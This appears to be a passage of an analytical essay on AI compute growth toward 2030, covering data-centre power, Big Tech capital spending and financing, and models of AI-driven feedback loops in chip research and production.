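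The power estimate extrapolates from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 H100s and needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computing. But by 2030 chips would do four times as much computing per watt, 8-bit numbers would double that, and the run would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so it would rise only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts.

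Later forecasts are similar. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the training compute of the largest models when it was published. The hardware for one such model would cost about $200 billion. The report concludes that it is feasible for all the main trends to continue until 2030. It lists loss of investor confidence, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts the largest training runs in 2030 at 4 to 16 GW. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the sites for those runs would cost about $150 billion to $600 billion.

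By late 2026, power capacity had grown faster than the 2024 study assumed. The study projected that the capacity of American AI data centres would grow from 3 GW to about 30 GW by 2030, or 1.5-fold a year. If half of the world's 30 GW at the end of 2025 was in the United States, American capacity had already reached 15 GW, growing more than twofold a year. The low end of the study's range for a single campus in 2030 was 1 GW, which Colossus 2 had almost reached by June 2026.

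The order of the limits also looks different from the forecast so far, since memory became scarce before electricity did. This doesn't refute the forecast, which was about 2030. Electricity could still be the tightest limit by then if memory makers expand and more states follow Texas.

Training runs have grown much less than the hardware would allow. Ostrovsky estimates that recent frontier runs used around 10^26 FLOP. If Colossus 2 ran for 100 days at 40 percent of its peak speed, it could do almost 4 × 10^27 FLOP, about 40 times as much. Developers keep their training compute secret, so some recent runs may be several times larger than 10^26 FLOP. Starting from 10^26 FLOP in mid-2026, a developer would need to increase the size of its runs more than fivefold a year to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

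The hardware for such a run may exist well before 2030. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by early 2028. In 300 days of training with 8-bit numbers, it could do about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, within a factor of three of the 2030 forecast. Meta would have to devote one of the world's largest data centres to a single model for most of a year, and few developers would want to do that while better methods keep appearing. The size of training runs in 2030 will therefore depend more on what developers think is the best use of their compute, and on what they can afford, than on power alone.

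### What the largest companies spend

Most of the money comes from a few companies. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft spent about $250 billion in 2024 on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. This capital expenditure, or capex, rose to about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Based on the companies' October announcements, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that they expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Spending grew 1.6-fold in 2025 and should grow about 1.8-fold in 2026. The figures include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services as well as AI, but AI accounts for most of the growth.

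| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow, same quarter | Expected capex, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

In October, none of the four gave a total for 2027, but all indicated that spending would rise. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion between them. 王 (2026) gives an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The lower figure would mean growth of 37 percent, and the higher one would mean growth as fast as in 2026.

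SpaceX has joined them. It planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The 2027 figure is more than any of the four expects to spend in 2026, and SpaceX would need a lot of outside money to reach it.

### Has spending overtaken cash flow?

A company can pay for equipment without outside funding as long as its operating cash flow, the cash its business generates, is larger than its capex. The difference between the two is free cash flow. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of the four companies and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Their capex was growing about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow about 23 percent. If those trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third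 quarter of 2026.

CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026) reports Binance Research's calculation that the five companies' capex of $230 billion exceeded their operating cash flow of $199 billion in that quarter. A cryptocurrency exchange's research arm is an unusual source for this, but the companies' own figures are consistent with its calculation. The free cash flows in the table add up to −$26 billion before counting Oracle, which was also spending more than it took in.

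The five companies also had a shortfall over a longer period. According to a Reuters analysis in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026), their capex for January to September was $556.9 billion and their operating cash flow was $542.9 billion. This was the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011. Cash flow had risen 29 percent, faster than its trend, but capex had doubled.

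Epoch AI's projections for individual companies were less accurate. It expected Alphabet to cross over around the start of 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of that year, but both did so in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet had unusual costs, including a $5.2 billion European fine, but its free cash flow would have been negative even without the fine. Microsoft had a surplus partly because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity, which left its spending about $5 billion below plan.

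A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. When Alphabet buys a server, it pays at once but deducts the cost from its profits over six years, which is called depreciation. About 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and network equipment, which last about six years, and the rest goes on data centres, which last 7 to 40 years. If all four companies split their $730 billion for 2026 in the same way, and the data centres last 20 years on average, that year's spending will reduce profits by about $90 billion a year at first. AWS and Google Cloud together made an operating profit of $29 billion in the third quarter, or $116 billion at an annual rate. The annual depreciation from one more year of spending at this level would therefore use up most of a profit that size if the spending brought in no new customers.

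### Who pays for the rest

The five companies first found extra money by cutting share buybacks, which fell from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion a year later, Murugaboopathy reports. Alphabet and Meta stopped buybacks entirely. The cuts freed $68 billion, but little is left to cut from shareholder payouts except dividends.

Borrowing has grown sharply. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter of 2026. Binance Research estimates that companies had issued about $419 billion of AI-related dollar bonds by mid-October, about 90 percent more than in all of 2025. Oracle is the most financially stretched of the five companies. Its capex was 174 percent of its operating cash flow in the financial year that ended in May, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026), and it planned to raise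 $45–50 billion from debt and new shares.

Even Alphabet has sold new shares. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* puts its planned sale at $85 billion. Issuing shares adds no debt but reduces existing owners' claim on future profits.

Leases let a company use a data centre that others have paid for. Meta has a 20 percent stake in projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, so its share is about $8 billion. Other investors provide the remaining $33 billion, which may never appear in Meta's capex, but Meta has still committed to paying rent, starting in 2028 and 2029. Alphabet had $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had not yet begun, and another $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its expected capex for 2026.

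Chip suppliers have begun to help their customers pay for chips. Finance.ua reports that Meta planned to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. A supplier that lends to a customer or guarantees its debt can sell more chips now. But if demand for AI falls, the supplier loses sales just as its customers struggle to repay. Orders also become a weaker sign of demand when the seller helps finance them.

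AI revenue is the only source that can pay for the expansion indefinitely. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew 39 percent at AWS, 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 103 percent at Google Cloud, according to 王. Customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of future business with Microsoft, 73 percent more than a year earlier. Some of this business comes from AI developers spending their investors' money, but not all of it does, since Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly twice its compute bill.

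### How long could spending keep growing this fast?

Worldwide, companies and governments would invest almost $1 trillion in data centres in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so this is about 0.8 percent of it. If spending grows by a factor *g* every year and world output by 5 percent, the time until spending reaches a share *S* of output is

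$$t = \frac{\ln(S / 0.0083)}{\ln(g / 1.05)}$$

| Annual growth in spending | Years to 2% of world output | Years to 5% | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.1 | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| 70% | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| 100% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

If investment in data centres keeps growing by 70 percent a year, it will reach 2 percent of world output in 2028, 5 percent around 2030 and 10 percent in 2031. All investment, including houses and power stations, is about a quarter of world output. At 10 percent, data centres would account for two fifths of that investment, and other industries would have to build much less or households would have to consume less. The present growth rate can therefore continue for perhaps three to five years, unless AI makes the whole economy grow faster.

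Slower growth in spending would slow the growth of compute almost in proportion. If spending stopped growing, the amount of compute added each year would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which is 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

### Will the returns justify the spending?

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. Meta's shares fell sharply in October after results that "looked pretty strong at first glance" (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Alphabet's fell 12.6 percent in a day, its largest one-day drop since listing. In late October, Financial Express reported that the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value that month (*Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*, 2026).

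Other problems contributed to these falls. Google's advertising revenue was lower than investors had expected, and Meta had $9.9 billion of legal costs. A 5.8 percent fall in an index is also not a collapse. But higher borrowing costs make deficits more expensive to finance, and the credit rating agency S&P expects six large data-centre companies to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery before 2029. Lenders would have to wait three years for that recovery. By then, the servers that companies buy today will be halfway through their expected lives, and newer chips may have made them less valuable.

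If lenders stopped lending to the five companies, they could still spend at close to the 2026 rate as long as they paid no dividends, because they generated $543 billion of cash in nine months. Their cash flow has been growing 23 to 29 percent a year. If capex grew at that pace and chips kept improving, the computing power added each year would still be about 1.6 to 1.9 times the previous year's. A crash would be worse than a loss of credit alone, because cloud revenue would fall as AI start-ups failed, while rent and interest would still be due.

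The case for spending far more depends on AI replacing a lot of human labour. Workers earn roughly half of world output, or $60 trillion a year. Suppose AI could do 5 percent of that work, worth $3 trillion, for a third of the price. AI companies would then earn $1 trillion a year and their customers would save $2 trillion. That revenue would equal the world's investment in data centres in 2026. Epoch AI similarly argues in *AI in 2030* that AI would be worth trillions of dollars if it significantly raised productivity across the economy.

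One objection is that a valuable technology can still be a poor investment. If several companies offer equally good AI, competition will push prices down towards the cost of running it, and customers will get most of the benefit. Employers may also take years to reorganise work around AI, even after it can do the work.

The outcome therefore depends on whether revenue catches up with spending before lenders and shareholders lose patience. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz calculated in 2026 that hyperscalers were spending $12 on new capacity for every dollar they earned from AI. If spending keeps growing 70 percent a year and AI revenue triples every year, as *AI in 2030* found for AI developers, revenue will catch up with annual spending in about 4.4 years. If revenue only doubles each year, catching up will take 15 years, far longer than investors could finance the gap. If it grows tenfold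 a year, as Anthropic's recently has, it will take less than a year and a half.

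## Could AI speed up the making of its own hardware?

Investors and customers can pay for more chips, but people still have to design them and build the factories. If AI did that work, each new batch of chips could run more AI workers, which could make the next batch better or larger. Davidson and colleagues describe two such feedback loops, one for the quality of chips and one for their number.

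### Better chips and more chips

In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the thinking that researchers do at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Existing factories then produce faster chips. Developers use these chips to train better models or run more copies, which adds more and better labour to chip research. The loop also includes new manufacturing methods, some of which would let the same factory make more chips.

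In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. In the full version, robots mine and transport the raw materials, and build and run the factories. The extra chips are used to train better AI, which designs better robots.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI companies to automate their own software research before chip research or chip production, because software research is entirely virtual and the companies can record it and use it as training data. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the know-how passes from experienced engineers to apprentices at companies that don't develop AI, and because engineers have to test many ideas physically. Chip production would probably come last, since it needs robots that can do a wide range of jobs, and robotics has progressed slowly.

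The hardware loops also need more cooperation. A software loop could run inside one American company, but a chip-technology loop would also involve companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

### How long each loop takes

| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| Start making a new design in an existing factory | Weeks |
| Bring a new manufacturing technology into existing factories | Months |
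| Make as many chips as already exist | About 12 months |
| Build new factories | Years |

The third delay is a rough estimate from Nvidia's AI revenue, which had been doubling about once a year. The delay is shorter when measured in computing power. If sales of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chip makers needed only about the first eight months of 2026 to sell as much as they had in all previous years. A large improvement also takes effect sooner than a small one, because if new chips are ten times as fast as the old ones, a tenth as many of them will double the world's computing power.

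Some improvements take longer to reach a factory. If AI designs a better lithography machine, ASML must build it and a chip maker must install it before it can print wafers. Discoveries in materials science can take even longer. In the production loop, robots that only assemble the last parts of a factory would save time much sooner than robots that also make the machines inside it.

AI might shorten these delays as it improves. Davidson and colleagues point out that fruit fly populations can double in about a day, so it is at least physically possible for things that contain computing power to multiply that fast. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and nobody knows how to build a chip factory that copies itself.

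### When would progress accelerate?

Replacing a few thousand chip researchers with millions of AI researchers could speed up progress once. For progress to keep accelerating after that, doubling the inputs to a feedback loop must more than double its output. The larger output then becomes the next input, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If doubling the inputs less than doubles the output, progress slows again after the first boost.

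For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues estimate that each doubling of all hardware research has produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Doubling AI labour alone would produce fewer, because AI would supply only the thinking, not the laboratories and test equipment. They still think it would probably produce more than one, and they put the chance that this loop would accelerate by itself at 65 percent. Adding the software loop raises the chance to 75 percent.

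They give the chip-production loop an 80 percent chance by itself, and all three loops together 90 percent. They reason that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. This alone gives steady exponential growth, and any improvement in the robots makes that growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials could slow it down, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

Growth theory supports this reasoning. In an ordinary economy, people can reinvest output to get more machines but not more workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that if AI can replace workers, reinvestment increases both. Growth then becomes explosive in standard models where doubling every input more than doubles output. The theory assumes that AI can substitute well enough for human labour, which is also the most doubtful assumption behind the chip-production loop.

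All these percentages are judgements, and Davidson and colleagues call them very rough. The estimates also leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower.

Acceleration matters less if the feedback loop soon reaches its limits. Davidson and colleagues think chip technology could still improve a millionfold (six orders of magnitude), and they estimate that producing more chips could add about five orders of magnitude on Earth. By their rule of thumb, the two together would amount to nearly four GPT generations. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

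All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could draw 30 GW. Five orders of magnitude more computing capacity, at today's efficiency, would draw 100,000 times as much, or 3,000 terawatts. That is about 150 times the world's present energy use and nearly 2 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Even if robots and factories build more of themselves at an accelerating rate, their number could take decades to grow 100,000-fold. That growth requires about 17 doublings, which would take 51 years at three years each. If the first doubling took three years and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, the total would fall to 25 years. For this loop to matter within a few years, AI would have to make construction much faster near the start.

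Davidson and colleagues therefore consider several possible sequences of events. In their gradual scenario, AI progress accelerates only once robots make chips, and at first progress is no faster than in 2020–2024. In a bumpier scenario, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly, then its progress slows until the hardware loops catch up. In the fastest, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip making before progress can slow.

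### One set of figures, two conclusions

The main historical evidence on returns to chip research comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) uses this result to argue against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Drug research shows the same pattern. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder for anyone to make.

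But the same figures imply a return of about five. At one doubling every two years, chips went through 21.5 doublings from 1971 to 2014. Research effort grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings in chips.

A standard equation from growth economics shows how both conclusions can follow:

$$\text{growth rate of } H = c \cdot \frac{R}{H^{0.19}}$$

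*H* is chip performance, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent is 1/5.2, which makes the equation fit the historical figures if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress.

| Research effort | Time for each doubling of chip performance |
|---|---|
| Stays constant | 14 percent longer than the last |
| Grows 7 percent a year, as from 1971 to 2014 | The same as the last |
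| Doubles whenever chip performance doubles | 43 percent shorter than the last |

Thorstad is right that ideas became harder to find. With only as many researchers as in 1971, doubling chip performance from its 2014 level would have taken 36 years. Davidson and colleagues describe the case in the last row, where better chips supply the extra researchers. Chip performance rose about three-million-fold over the period, so research effort that grew in proportion would have far exceeded the 18-fold increase needed.

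The last row assumes that AI can do all the research and that doubling performance doubles the amount of research done. If thinking accounts for half of the research input and equipment for the other half, doubling only the thinking yields about 2.6 doublings of performance. It yields less than one doubling if thinking accounts for less than about a fifth of the input. If thinking and equipment are poor substitutes, equipment becomes a bottleneck in hardware research, as compute does in software research.

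The return may also be lower now than it was from 1971 to 2014, though the estimate depends heavily on the measure of progress. If research effort still grows 7 percent a year, the 1.15-fold annual growth in transistor density on TSMC's roadmap implies a return of about 2. The slower density growth that Tom's Hardware expects for future generations, 15 to 20 percent every three years, implies only 0.7 to 0.9. Performance per dollar, which has grown about 1.3-fold a year, still implies almost 4. If chip companies now expand their research faster than 7 percent a year, all of these estimates are too high.

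Bostrom's worked example of the crossover assumes that the effort behind Moore's law was constant, and Thorstad also uses the 18-fold figure to dispute this. But correcting the assumption makes little difference if *I* measures hardware performance. Recalcitrance then fell as roughly 1/*I*^0.81 instead of 1/*I*, and Bostrom's model still predicts explosive growth once the system supplies its own effort.

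A stronger objection from Thorstad is that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power brought steady gains at best. If every doubling of hardware adds a fixed amount of intelligence, recalcitrance rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014.

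This objection only partly applies to the chip-technology loop, because the loop can work without smarter AI. Twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. How much that helps depends on how well chip research can be split among them.

### What AI has done in chip design

The best-known attempt to automate a step of chip design comes from Google. Engineers must arrange a chip's many blocks so that the wires between them are short and don't crowd together. In a 2021 article in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported that a reinforcement-learning system could produce layouts as good as or better than those of engineers, in under six hours instead of months. The system, which Google later named AlphaChip, first trains on other designs. It then places the large blocks one at a time and gets a score for the complete layout.

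Other researchers disputed these results. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that a commercial program usually did better. Simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps those that help, also usually did better. Igor Markov, who worked for the chip-design software company Synopsys, argued that the article left out data that others needed to check it. Google's team replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had not first trained the system on other chip designs and had used far less computing power. *Nature* reviewed the article and let it stand with an addendum.

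Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is that the company kept using it. Google says AlphaChip placed 25 blocks of Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU, with wires 6.2 percent shorter on average than in its engineers' layouts. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the TPU designs are secret. Even if the figure is right, slightly shorter wires account for only a small part of the improvement from one generation of chips to the next.

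In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to computer code and keeps the ones that score best. It proposed removing unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices, and Google adopted the change for a future TPU. Google's ordinary design tools found the same simplification at a later step. AlphaEvolve may have helped more through software improvements, which Google could use at once on machines it already owned. It found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity worldwide, and produced faster code that cut the training time of Gemini models by 1 percent.

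Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate chip design. Investors valued the company at $4 billion in January 2026, based more on hope than on what its tools can do. AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve each improved part of a chip that engineers designed. That is still far from automating the research departments of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

### Better designs don't build factories

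A better design can get more computing out of each wafer, but it doesn't increase the number of wafers a factory makes. If every generation raised speed per piece of silicon 1.25-fold, as Nvidia's first Blackwell chips did, it would take three generations to double a factory's output of computing power. The rest of Blackwell's gain required more silicon from factories.

Faster design also shortens only part of the wait for new chips. Suppose engineers need 24 months to design a chip, and the factory needs 4 months to deliver the first ones and another 10 to make enough of them to matter. If AI cuts the design time to one month, the total falls from 38 months to 15, so making design 24 times as fast makes the whole cycle only about 2.5 times as fast.

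Software can help factories directly, too. Before a factory can print a new chip, engineers must calculate the patterns on the masks. Nvidia said in 2023 that its cuLitho software could do overnight what had taken two weeks for a typical mask, and TSMC began using it in production in 2024. Most of the gain came from running the calculation on GPUs, although Nvidia says generative AI has since doubled the speed. Even with faster mask calculations, the wafers still take months to make.

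AI can also help chip makers find the causes of defects. If 70 percent of a factory's dies work, eliminating every defect would raise its output of working dies by 43 percent, but the factory could make that gain only once. To increase output many times over, companies would still need more buildings and machines, and AI has done little so far to speed up their construction.

### Davidson's takeoff model

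Formal models can combine these loops with investment and automation. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, is an early example. It assumes that each doubling of cumulative hardware research yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, with less progress near physical limits. In the model, new technology takes about a year to reach the chips on sale, and AI adds to both hardware and software research as it takes over more tasks.

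Davidson's main estimate was that AI had about a 50 percent chance of going from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them in less than three years. Davidson and colleagues later noted that even very aggressive assumptions in this kind of model give a takeoff of months, so the model doesn't support Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff in minutes, hours or days.

The weakest premise is the size of the "FLOP gap", the difference in effective training compute between AI that begins to have a significant effect on the economy and AI that can do everything. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes four years, and crossing a gap of two takes two. Nobody has a good way to measure the gap in advance. The model also assumes that more effective compute will eventually automate every task.

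### GATE: hardware as an investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also uses a FLOP gap, but adds a more detailed account of how money becomes hardware. Its equation for chip technology is

$$\frac{\dot H}{H} = \theta\, H^{-\phi}\, I^{\lambda} \times \frac{\log H_{\max} - \log H}{\log H_{\max} - \log H_0}$$

*H* is computing power per dollar, and the left side is its growth rate. *I* is spending on hardware research, and θ and λ set how much progress that spending brings. If φ is positive, progress gets harder as chips improve. The last fraction slows growth as *H* rises from its starting value *H*₀ towards a physical maximum. If that maximum is a million times *H*₀, a thousandfold improvement cuts the fraction to one half.

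Better software improves every chip already in use, but better hardware technology helps only when someone buys new chips. GATE cites an estimate that the existing stock loses about 30 percent of its capacity a year through wear and obsolescence. Suppose companies buy just enough chips to replace that loss, and a new design then doubles the performance they get for the same money. Total computing power rises by only 26 percent in the first year, and takes 2.3 years to get halfway to its new level. Doubling software efficiency would double effective compute at once.

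GATE also makes rapid expansion expensive. If buyers add *x* times the existing stock in a year, the average cost per chip rises by a factor of

$$\frac{(1 + a x)^{\chi} - 1}{\chi a x}$$

The parameters *a* and χ set how steeply costs rise, and Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With *a* = 1 and χ = 3, chosen here for illustration, adding 10 percent to the stock raises the cost per chip by 10 percent. Doubling the stock raises the cost 2.3-fold, and tripling the stock raises it 4.3-fold. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, but buyers got more performance per dollar than the year before, so these example values are too pessimistic for that year.

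GATE is a simulator and doesn't give a single forecast. Its main result is that AI progress and economic growth can reinforce each other, at a speed that depends mostly on the FLOP gap. For hardware, its weakest premise is that a single planner makes every investment for the benefit of society. Such a planner would build a memory factory whenever the expected benefits were large enough, but real memory makers may hold back because they fear a glut or want to keep prices high. On the other hand, GATE leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI, which could make its estimates of economic growth too low.

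### Cunningham and colleagues: hardware as something money buys

The basic model of Cunningham and colleagues holds compute fixed, so it has no hardware loop. They estimate that each ECI point has raised research productivity by 9 percent, less than the 15 percent needed for acceleration. The estimate spreads a fourfold productivity gain, reported by Anthropic employees, over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and say they have "almost no evidence" for how research responds to better AI. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

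Fixed compute could also hold back software progress in a way this basic model leaves out. An appendix gives the extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 10, capability can't exceed 100 however good the algorithms become. Increasing *T* to 100 raises the ceiling to 10,000. Under this formula, a software acceleration would stall until developers had more hardware.

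Another version of the model lets developers spend the income from better AI on more compute. Leaving out data, and assuming as in their calibration that software efficiency grows as fast as research effort, the condition for acceleration becomes

$$6.5\,r + 6.5\,b\,(1 + s) > 1$$

Here *r* is the gain in research productivity from one ECI point, *b* is the resulting increase in the developer's budget, and *s* is compute's share of research spending. The number 6.5 converts growth in compute into ECI points. Without extra income, *b* = 0 and *r* must be at least 0.15, as before.

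If *r* is 0.09 and compute takes two thirds of research spending, *b* needs to be only about 0.04. The developer's budget would then have to nearly double over the 16 points between the two Claude models. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than that. But an acceleration is not necessarily under way, because revenue also grows as customers learn to use AI, and developers still rely heavily on investors' money. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated this version of the model.

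The model's weakest assumption about hardware is that compute grows in proportion to the money available. This may be reasonable for one developer, which can buy more chips without changing their price much, but it fails when every developer's budget grows at once. With a supply elasticity of 1, quadrupling the industry's spending only doubles the number of chips, so *b* would have to be about 0.08 instead of 0.04. AI could ease this limit on supply by improving chip technology or building factories, but the model includes neither, and Cunningham and colleagues leave research on hardware to future work.
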